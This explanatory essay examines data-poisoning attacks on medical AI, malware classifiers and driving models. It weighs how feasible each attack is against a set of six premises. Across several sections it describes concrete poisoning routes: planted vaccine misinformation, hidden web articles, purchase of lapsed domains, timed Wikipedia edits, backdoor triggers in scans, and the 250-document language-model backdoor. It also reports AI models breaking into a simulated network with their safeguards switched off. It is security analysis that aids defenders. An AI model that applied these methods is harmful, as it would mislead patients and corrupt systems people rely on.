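The smallest attack concerned vaccines. The researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.001%, using 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. Harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. TechSpot reports that, with the same share of false text, over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. The two figures may measure different things, but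 neither supports Tangermann's headline, which describes the whole model as compromised.

The evidence for harm at 0.001% is also fairly weak. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, gives a *p*-value of 0.038 for the increase. If the false articles had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about once in 26 experiments. Carew also notes that the researchers used only one training collection.

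Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. They reached this figure by scaling up, since with 20 times as much training text, it takes 20 times as many articles to make up the same share. A summary for doctors by NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, gives the impression that they put misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but they attacked only models they had trained themselves.

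The number of articles an attacker needs probably depends more on how much accurate text exists about the topic than on the size of the whole collection. Rare patterns are easy to poison in malware classifiers for the same reason. Much has been written accurately about vaccines, so a topic with less coverage, such as a rare disease or a new drug, might take fewer than 2,000 articles.

An attacker would also have to get the articles into the training data. Alber and colleagues put them there directly, so their results do not show how many would get past a developer's filters. They also showed that a web page can contain a false article that is hidden from visitors but that a crawler may collect. Their example was a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

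### Why ordinary tests missed it, and a check that worked better

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks tested. These benchmarks consist mostly of exam-style questions, whereas the harm appeared in free-form text. A model can presumably still choose the right answer from a list after it has become more likely to produce a false claim about vaccines in free-form text.

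Giving the models more careful instructions did not solve the problem, and neither did training them further on examples of good answers. A separate program worked better. It checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. The program picks out the medical terms in an answer and checks whether the graph contains the relationship stated between them. It can run on an ordinary computer and work with any language model.

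*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) reports that the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply that about 20% of the passages it flagged were false alarms. That proportion would be higher for a chatbot that rarely gives harmful answers, because nearly everything checked would be harmless. Antivirus companies need very low false-positive rates for the same reason. The check would also flag correct statements about new treatments if its knowledge graph were out of date.

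### The disease that did not exist

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania and attributed it to blue light from screens. She mentioned it in blogs and posted two fake papers on a preprint server, a site for research that no journal has reviewed. She wanted to show her students how information travels from the web into language models.

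The papers were easy to recognise as fake. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that one stated that it was made up, and that the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Several chatbots nevertheless described bixonimania as real. The medical journal *Cureus* published a paper that cited it and later retracted that paper, according to Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*.

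Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages used to train language models. If the chatbots had learned about bixonimania from training data, this would be a real case of poisoning commercial models. The dates make that unlikely for the earliest answers. To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, dates the start of the project to March 2024 and one of Microsoft Copilot's answers to 13 April. The first preprint appeared on 26 April, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, so Copilot can't have got that answer from the preprints. The blogs might have been its source. A developer is very unlikely to have collected them, trained a model on them and released it within about six weeks, but Copilot could search the web, so it could have read them directly.

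A chatbot asked what bixonimania is could also have made up its answer. According to the fact-checking site Lenz, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York ran an experiment in 2025 in which they gave chatbots descriptions of fictional patients, each containing one invented disease, symptom or test. The chatbots repeated and elaborated on the invented terms, although nobody had planted false information about them online.

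Osmanovic Thunström also described only the symptoms to a chatbot, which ruled out several real conditions before suggesting bixonimania by name. The chatbot is unlikely to have invented the name, so it must have got it from either a live search or its training data. She mentions both possibilities, but her account does not show which is correct. Later models may well have been trained on the preprints or the retracted paper, but nobody has published a test that distinguishes the two sources, such as asking a model with its web search switched off.

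The early answers are therefore better evidence about live search than about poisoning. The preprint server has since taken both papers down. Straight Arrow News found in 2026 that the chatbots' answers had become more sceptical. ChatGPT had called bixonimania probably made up, though Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, had recently described it as an emerging disease. By then the chatbots could also find news reports about the hoax, so the change does not prove that they had become better at recognising fake research.

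### Scans with hidden triggers

Backdoors in medical image classifiers work like those in road-sign detectors, with a mark on the scan as the trigger and a false diagnosis as the label. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes finding the poisoned scans by combining two suspicion scores. One comes from the kind of spectral filter that Severi and colleagues tried on malware, and the other from a method that groups images by the model's internal responses to them. The study cites November 2025 guidance in which a coalition of more than 400 healthcare organisations listed model poisoning among the threats that call for dedicated defences in AI medical devices.

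A hospital that adapts a large pretrained model may use very few images of its own. *BAPLe++* (2026) studies backdoors in such models on six collections of X-rays and tissue slides, with only 32 training images for each diagnosis. With two possible diagnoses and the study's poisoning rate of 5%, about three of the 64 images would be poisoned. The trigger combines a small patch in the corner of the image with faint noise that changes each pixel's brightness by at most 3% of the full range. The experiments try every diagnosis as the attacker's target, so they include both sick patients classified as healthy and healthy patients classified as sick.

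It is less clear who would use such a backdoor. A malware author can add a trigger to their own program, but a patient doesn't control the image file that a hospital's scanner produces. Someone who can insert a trigger into that file already has access to the hospital's systems, and might find it easier to alter the scan or the report directly. An insider at a company that sells the model would need the same access at every hospital that bought it.

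A trigger that occurs naturally would avoid this problem. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train a model to miss disease in patients of a particular race, without marking any scans. They cite research showing that models can recognise a patient's race from medical images, which makes the attack plausible, but that research did not test poisoning. The training data would also include many correctly labelled scans from patients of that race, whereas few would have an odd patch in a corner, so the attacker would probably need far more poisoned scans than with a patch.

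### Drug doses

One of the best-known medical examples of poisoning concerns warfarin, a blood thinner whose safe dose varies greatly between patients. Too little can fail to prevent a clot, and too much can cause dangerous bleeding. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski and colleagues attacked regression models, which predict a number instead of a category. They used an optimisation method to find the false training records that would increase a model's errors most.

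The attack changed the recommended dose for half of the patients by an average of 139%. For a tenth of those patients, or about 5% of the total, it changed the dose by 359%. A simpler attack, which needed very little information about the model, also worked reasonably well on the datasets it was tested on.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) also tested an attack on warfarin dosing, with false records making up 2% of the data. A defence called iTrim significantly reduced the number of patients who received an unacceptable dose because of the poisoning. Both studies assume that the attacker can write false doses into the training records, which a member of the public can't do.

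### Training across several hospitals

Privacy rules make it hard for hospitals to pool patients' records, so some use federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator. If Δ₁ to Δₙ are the changes from *n* hospitals, the simplest method is to add their average to the old model:

new model = old model + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / *n*

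With 50 hospitals, averaging reduces each hospital's change to a fiftieth of its size, but a malicious hospital can compensate by sending a change 50 times as large. Coordinators can prevent this by limiting the size of each change or by using a rule that ignores outliers. But attackers have got around such rules in simulations by keeping their changes within the normal range. A strict rule may also discard legitimate changes from a specialist cancer centre because its patients are unusual, as the malware filters did with rare goodware.

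Abtahi and colleagues give an example in which one of 50 hospitals contributes 20,000 records, 250 of them poisoned. The poisoned records make up 0.025% of the data from all the hospitals, a share they describe as invisible to statistical checks. But the same records are about 1.25% of that hospital's own data. If the attacker is a single employee, the hospital therefore has a much better chance of finding the records than the coordinator, who can't see any of them. If the hospital itself is malicious, nobody else can inspect its data.

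In one scenario for joint training, a single compromised hospital out of 20 to 50 causes the shared model to misclassify rare cancers everywhere it is used. The scenario is based on simulations, not on an attack against real hospitals training a model together. The same concern has been raised about the European Health Data Space, a planned system for connecting the health data of about 450 million people in 27 countries. Differences between countries could also help defenders, since a poisoned model might disagree noticeably with models from other countries.

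### The claim that a few hundred samples are enough

Abtahi and colleagues conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare AI system, however large its training set is. They ran no attacks themselves, and the table shows the figures they took from other people's experiments.

| Type of model | Poisoned samples | Success rate | Where the experiments took place |
|---|---|---|---|
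| Language models | 250–500 | 60–80% | Standard language datasets |
| Older image classifiers (convolutional networks) | 100–500 | 70–95% | Mostly general image collections, some medical ones |
| Newer image classifiers (vision transformers) | 200–400 | 65–85% | General image benchmarks |
| Jointly trained language models | 250 | at least 60% | Simulation with one malicious participant |
| Scheduling software that learns by trial and error | 150–300 | 65–80% | Simulation |

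Some of the references don't support these figures well. For medical scans, Abtahi and colleagues mainly cite *BadNets*, whose experiments used handwritten digits and road signs. Their main reference for vision transformers is from 2018, about two years before researchers introduced that type of model. They list further studies in a supplement, but the main text gives little reason to think anyone has tested these numbers on a hospital's system.

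The claim that the size of the training set doesn't matter comes mainly from a 2025 study of language models, and Abtahi and colleagues also apply it to scans. The claim is plausible for a backdoor with a rare trigger, because clean data does little to weaken it, but much less plausible for an attack like the one on vaccine information, where false text competes with accurate text on the same subject.

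Abtahi and colleagues estimate that poisoning would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, and sometimes for years. They acknowledge that these estimates are expert judgements and say that their scenarios are meant for planning defences.

### Privacy rules and medical review

A hospital that suspects poisoning may need to compare many patients' records, for instance to find visits with oddly similar histories. The main American and European privacy laws, HIPAA and the GDPR, restrict such comparisons, though Abtahi and colleagues don't think they forbid them. Both laws allow some processing for healthcare operations or security, but a hospital has to document its reasons and set up formal procedures. Most hospitals avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. An antivirus company can examine a suspicious program with far fewer restrictions.

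In medicine, a doctor often sees the model's answer before anyone acts on it, a safeguard that malware detection mostly lacks. How much this helps depends on the error. A pharmacist would probably question a warfarin dose more than twice the expected one, and patients on warfarin have regular blood tests that would reveal a wrong dose. Software can also reject values outside a safe range, but a poisoned model could still recommend a plausible dose that is wrong for the patient.

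A missed tumour is harder to catch. A radiologist who reads every scan independently might find it, but one who starts with the scans a model has marked as urgent might not see it for days. Radiologists disagree on about 3–5% of cases, according to Abtahi and colleagues. A hospital that reads 1,000 scans a day would therefore have 30 to 50 disagreements a day, and one more caused by a backdoor would not stand out.

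Researchers have proposed running several models from different makers and looking for patterns in their disagreements, such as a sudden increase in disagreements about patients of one age or ethnic group. They helped invent the method, called MEDLEY, and say that nobody has yet tested its cost or feasibility in a clinic. It would also require a hospital to compare results across groups of patients, which privacy rules make cumbersome.

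About one in six American adults ask a chatbot for medical advice at least once a month, according to surveys cited by Straight Arrow News. Often no doctor checks the answer. Strangers can also tamper with a chatbot's training data more easily than with that of other medical systems. A false claim about vaccines might therefore affect patients without passing any of the checks that protect them from a wrong dose or a misread scan.

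## Whether the risk is general, premise by premise

Researchers have poisoned malware classifiers, driving models and medical models in the laboratory. But the three fields may not face the same risk, because a real attack has to get through several stages that most experiments skip. The argument that a field is exposed rests on six premises:

1. Outsiders can add to its training data.
2. They can obtain the labels they need.
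3. A small amount of planted data is enough.
4. The poison survives cleaning and retraining.
5. Someone gains from the error and, if the attack uses a trigger, can present it to the model.
6. No other safeguard catches the error.

A single attack has to satisfy all six premises. In medicine, for example, strangers can write web pages that chatbots learn from, and false records can more than double a recommended dose of warfarin, but the dosing model doesn't learn from strangers' web pages. The conclusion is also less certain than any one premise. If each premise had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all six hold would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

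### Getting data in

Most research on poisoning assumes the first premise. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested it on large collections of images from the web. Many of these collections are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and put anything at the addresses where the original images were.

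Carlini and colleagues checked the prices of lapsed domains that had hosted images in ten popular datasets. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. The researchers bought six domains from each dataset and served no images from them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

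They also studied Wikipedia, which many developers use to train language models. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the site, which keep any vandalism present when they are made. The copying follows a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time false edits to be copied before volunteers remove them. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get false edits into the copies of 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no edits themselves, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

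Some of these weaknesses have since shrunk. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, six of the ten datasets began publishing a hash of each image, so developers can discard images that have changed. Checking hashes also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. Three newer datasets came out without hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed delaying the release of each copy by a day, which would raise the share of bad edits caught in time from about 50% to 90%.

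One objection is that nobody seems to have carried out such an attack. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and begun to serve different pictures. They found one, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. The search covered one method of attack and ended in 2022, so it is weak evidence about what has happened since. It does suggest that an attack can be possible for years without anyone carrying it out.

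The first premise clearly holds for antivirus companies, since strangers got thousands of crafted files to them in 2013, although it is not public which uploads they train on. It also holds for chatbots. It mostly fails for carmakers and hospitals, which collect much of their own data. They are still exposed indirectly if they adapt a public model trained on images from the web.

### Getting the right labels

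Someone who buys an expired domain can change the images it hosts but not their captions, which are fixed in the published list. Carlini and colleagues got around this by choosing images whose captions already had the wording they wanted. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a dataset of 400 million, or 0.00025% of it, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. With the same number of replaced images, they made a safety filter classify a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

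An attacker who can't write labels may therefore still be able to find suitable ones, as clean-label attacks on malware classifiers do. An attacker can also get harmless programs labelled malicious on VirusTotal, although nobody has shown how to get malicious programs labelled harmless there. Language models need no separate labels, because they learn to predict the next word, and whoever writes a web page supplies all its words.

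This premise is weaker for cars and hospitals, where employees, contractors or doctors assign most of the labels. An outsider could try to mislead them, as in the lane-detection attack that used photographs whose content changed when software shrank them. A company could defeat this attack by having people label the shrunken photographs. A dishonest labelling firm is harder to guard against, but it is not really an outsider because it already has a contract with the company.

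### How much is enough

Researchers usually report the amount of poison as a share of the training set. This makes large training sets look safe, because 0.25% is 1,500 files in EMBER but 250,000 in a commercial collection of 100 million. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of files, a larger collection offers no protection.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data, at least for some backdoors in language models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and gave larger models proportionally more text to learn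 from.

They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text. Each contained a piece of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random words and fragments. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. With 250 documents, the attack worked on models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

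Simple arithmetic shows why the number can stay constant for one attack and grow for another. If *b* benign and *m* malicious files already carry a pattern, rearranging the earlier formula gives the number of benign files that an attacker must add to raise the benign share to *s*:

*k* = *sm* / (1 − *s*) − *b*

If the pattern occurs at a steady rate in clean data, *b* and *m* grow with the training set, and so does *k*. In the earlier example, 600 planted files were enough in a training set of 600,000. If the pattern were equally common in 100 million files, the attacker would need 100,000. But if the pattern never occurs in clean data, *b* and *m* stay at zero however large the training set is, and the attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern.

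Clean data contains accurate text about vaccines but never a made-up trigger phrase, so Alber and colleagues were probably right to scale up their estimate for a larger model. For malware, a trigger made of very rare values may need a fixed number of files, while one that imitates common goodware probably needs more as the collection grows.

The figure of 250 should not be applied directly to malware classifiers. Larger language models need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which may offset some of the dilution by clean text. A classifier with a fixed number of decision trees lacks this advantage and may leave out a rare pattern. Souly and colleagues did find the same effect without changing the size of the model, though this was also in a neural network. When they gave an existing model further training, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned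 ones the attack needed.

The difference is just as large for cars. In a training set of ten million images, the smallest attack by Han and colleagues would take about 55,000 planted images if its success depends on their share of the set, but still only 20 if it depends on their number.

Souly and colleagues chose the gibberish backdoor because they could measure it without training the model further. It did not leak data, give false medical advice or write harmful code, and more complicated behaviour like this might take more documents. They also made a model switch from English to German after a trigger, and made others comply with harmful requests. They planted the harmful-request backdoor in the smaller datasets that developers use for later training, which are harder for strangers to reach. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not measure how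 many a real attacker would have to publish.

### Surviving cleaning and retraining

The German backdoor slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training some of the models that had it on clean text. The rate depended on how they had spread the poison through the earlier training data, but they tried too few arrangements to explain the differences. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training developers do before release. Earlier studies they cite found that backdoors can persist, but one used smaller models and another did not plant its backdoors in the first stage.

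Developers also filter their data, which might stop the gibberish attack before training, since a document that suddenly turns into random words should be easy to find. Fluent text containing a false claim would be harder to catch, just as blended triggers were harder for malware filters to find than sparse ones.

The third and fourth premises partly conflict, because the patterns that need the fewest planted examples are also the easiest to find. Utomo and colleagues built a trigger that was both effective and hard to find, but their planted examples made up 1% of the training set.

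A company that retrains on its whole archive keeps any planted files. Likewise, a false edit to Wikipedia stays in old copies of the site after a volunteer corrects the live page. Further training on clean images only partly removed the backdoors in driving models. On balance, the fourth premise holds often enough that companies shouldn't rely on routine retraining to remove poison.

### Who would choose poisoning

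Even if poisoning works, attackers may have easier ways to get what they want. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make the best-known version of this argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Many academic attacks depend on gradients, which attackers can use to find the small changes to an input that would most affect the model's answer. Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta and two security companies, argue that criminals mostly use guesswork and simple tricks instead.

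Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector couldn't confidently classify 9,174 pages. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them before finding 100 that someone might have altered to fool it. The most common tricks were restyling the company's name, blurring its logo and cropping the image, none of which requires any knowledge of the model. In their slides, the researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." They admit that they can't rule it out, because a finished page doesn't show how someone designed it.

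Gradients matter less than they may seem to. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the ones that work. Poisoning may not need gradients either, since anyone can upload harmless files that share an odd feature. The argument about cost applies to both evasion and poisoning. Apruzzese and colleagues note that a criminal would poison a dataset to get past the detector, not for its own sake. Poisoning is only one way to do that.

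Suppose an attempt at poisoning costs *C* and works with probability *q*. Let *n* be the number of malware versions the attacker releases before the company repairs its model. Evasion costs *e* for each version, and adding a trigger costs *t*. Poisoning is the cheaper choice on average only if

*C* < *qn*(*e* − *t*)

In an invented example where evasion costs $100 per version, a trigger costs $10, the attacker releases 500 versions and poisoning has a 10% chance of working, the attempt is worth up to $4,500. Poisoning therefore suits a group that releases a lot of malware and finds evasion expensive. It makes little sense for someone with only one program to hide, or while a cheap evasion method still works.

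Surveys of companies broadly support the sceptics. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, found that evasion and poisoning occur, but attacks on machine learning are less common than other security incidents. It also cites an earlier study of 28 organisations in which poisoning was the greatest concern. Apruzzese and colleagues report that most participants in that study did not know how to respond to such attacks. They also searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022 and found that only 2 of about 1,600 reports matched "evasion" and 6 matched "adversarial machine learning".

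*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mainly from MITRE's catalogue. It argues that academics carried out some of them without malice, and it is unclear who would want to do the same maliciously. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relied on Apruzzese and colleagues' finding that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors.

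The lack of known cases is less convincing for poisoning than for evasion, because a successful backdoor is harder to trace. The spammers who tried to poison Gmail's filter are also a counterexample. They presumably did so because evading it had become harder, and malware authors might also turn to poisoning if detectors improved.

A malware author fits the fifth premise well, because they profit from each infection and can put the trigger in their own program. A company that wants a rival's software flagged doesn't need a trigger. The premise is weaker for cars. Anyone can put a cone or a sticker on a road, but someone who wants to disrupt a car has easier methods than poisoning. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an experiment in which real cars stopped for "phantom" figures with no depth, though no one had poisoned the cars' models.

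It is also weak for scan readers, because patients don't control the image files. Chatbots are different, because a false claim can do harm without a trigger. Someone selling a useless remedy would benefit whenever a chatbot recommended it. But the seller could also publish a page for the chatbot to find in a live search, which might work within days rather than after the next round of training.

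### Whether attackers lack the skill

In 2026, AI systems have much weakened the objection that the known attacks, most of them designed by trained researchers, are too difficult for ordinary criminals. On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both succeeded in every completed run without human help, while an older model failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168.

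The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a setup error gave the models more access than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. In Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI adds that real attackers would also face safeguards and monitoring on the public models. OpenAI says that when it tests attempts to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the older model.

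Those safeguards may not protect companies for long. The NCSC expects models that anyone can download and run to reach a similar level during 2027, because they have recently been four to six months behind. AISI cautions that its measurements of this gap don't predict whether such models will match the latest jumps in ability. Criminals already use AI. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* cites a May 2026 Google report on criminals preparing a mass attack with an exploit that Google was highly confident AI had helped develop.

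None of these tests involved poisoning, but they required some of the same skills. The models in Zero Energy formed and tested hypotheses about unfamiliar systems and built their own tools. A poisoner has to do similar work to learn what makes an antivirus engine react, or to alter hundreds of programs without breaking them. The difficulty of this work may not keep criminals away.

Skill was probably not the main obstacle, though. Even a very capable AI agent can't deduce from outside which features a company measures or which uploads it trains on. It could find out by breaking into the company, and might then also be able to change the training data or labels directly. Such a break-in would matter most for carmakers and hospitals, whose main protection against poisoning is that strangers can't reach their data. But an intruder in a hospital's network could make money sooner by locking its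 files and demanding a ransom.

AI makes evasion cheaper too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short security challenges at least once, in a set that included evasion tasks. If AI reduced the cost of evasion in the example above from $100 to $20 per version, a poisoning attempt would be worth at most $500 instead of $4,500. Better AI therefore makes poisoning more feasible, but not necessarily more attractive.

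### What else might catch the error

A poisoned model is often only one part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook fights spam in four stages. The first three check for automated activity, fake accounts and unusual behaviour, and only the fourth relies mainly on models that judge content. A spammer who poisoned one of those models would still have to get past the earlier stages. Spammers also can't tell which stage blocked them, so it is harder for them to learn from failure.

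Other safeguards reduce the harm from a backdoor but may not eliminate it. Suppose a malware classifier normally misses 5% of malicious files, and a second detector that watches programs run misses 10% of the files the classifier missed. Together they miss 0.5%. If a backdoor lets 90% of one group's malware past the classifier, 9% of it gets past both. The second detector still stops most of the malware that reaches it, but 18 times as much of the group's malware gets through as before. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes.

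Other sensors in a car or staff in a hospital would catch only some errors. People who ask a chatbot about their health often have no such check, so the sixth premise is strongest in their case.

The table applies the six premises to each field, with separate entries for the two kinds of antivirus error and the two main kinds of medical AI. "Yes" means the premise holds, which supports the case that the field is exposed.

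| Premise | Malware passed as harmless | Harmless software flagged | Self-driving cars | Medical chatbots | Scan readers and dosing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsiders can add data | Yes | Yes | Rarely, mainly through public models and datasets | Yes | Rarely, mainly through suppliers |
| 2. They can obtain the labels | Yes, for clean-label backdoors | Yes, shown on VirusTotal | Usually only with help from a labelling firm | Yes, text needs no separate label | Usually only with an insider's help |
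| 3. A small amount is enough | In the laboratory; unknown at commercial scale | In the laboratory, for one chosen program | In the laboratory, on small datasets | Yes for a rare trigger; less so for well-covered topics | In the laboratory, on small datasets |
| 4. The poison survives | Often, if it resembles ordinary goodware | Often, unless the company removes near-duplicates | Partly, in the few tests | Unknown after filtering and safety training | Little tested |
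| 5. Someone gains and can present any trigger | Yes, but evasion is usually cheaper | Yes, and no trigger is needed | Trigger is easy to present, but the motive is weak | Yes, but misleading live search is quicker | Weak, since patients don't control the files |
| 6. No other safeguard catches it | Sometimes | Mainly for small developers' programs | Sometimes, depending on the error | Often | Sometimes, more for missed disease than for extreme doses |
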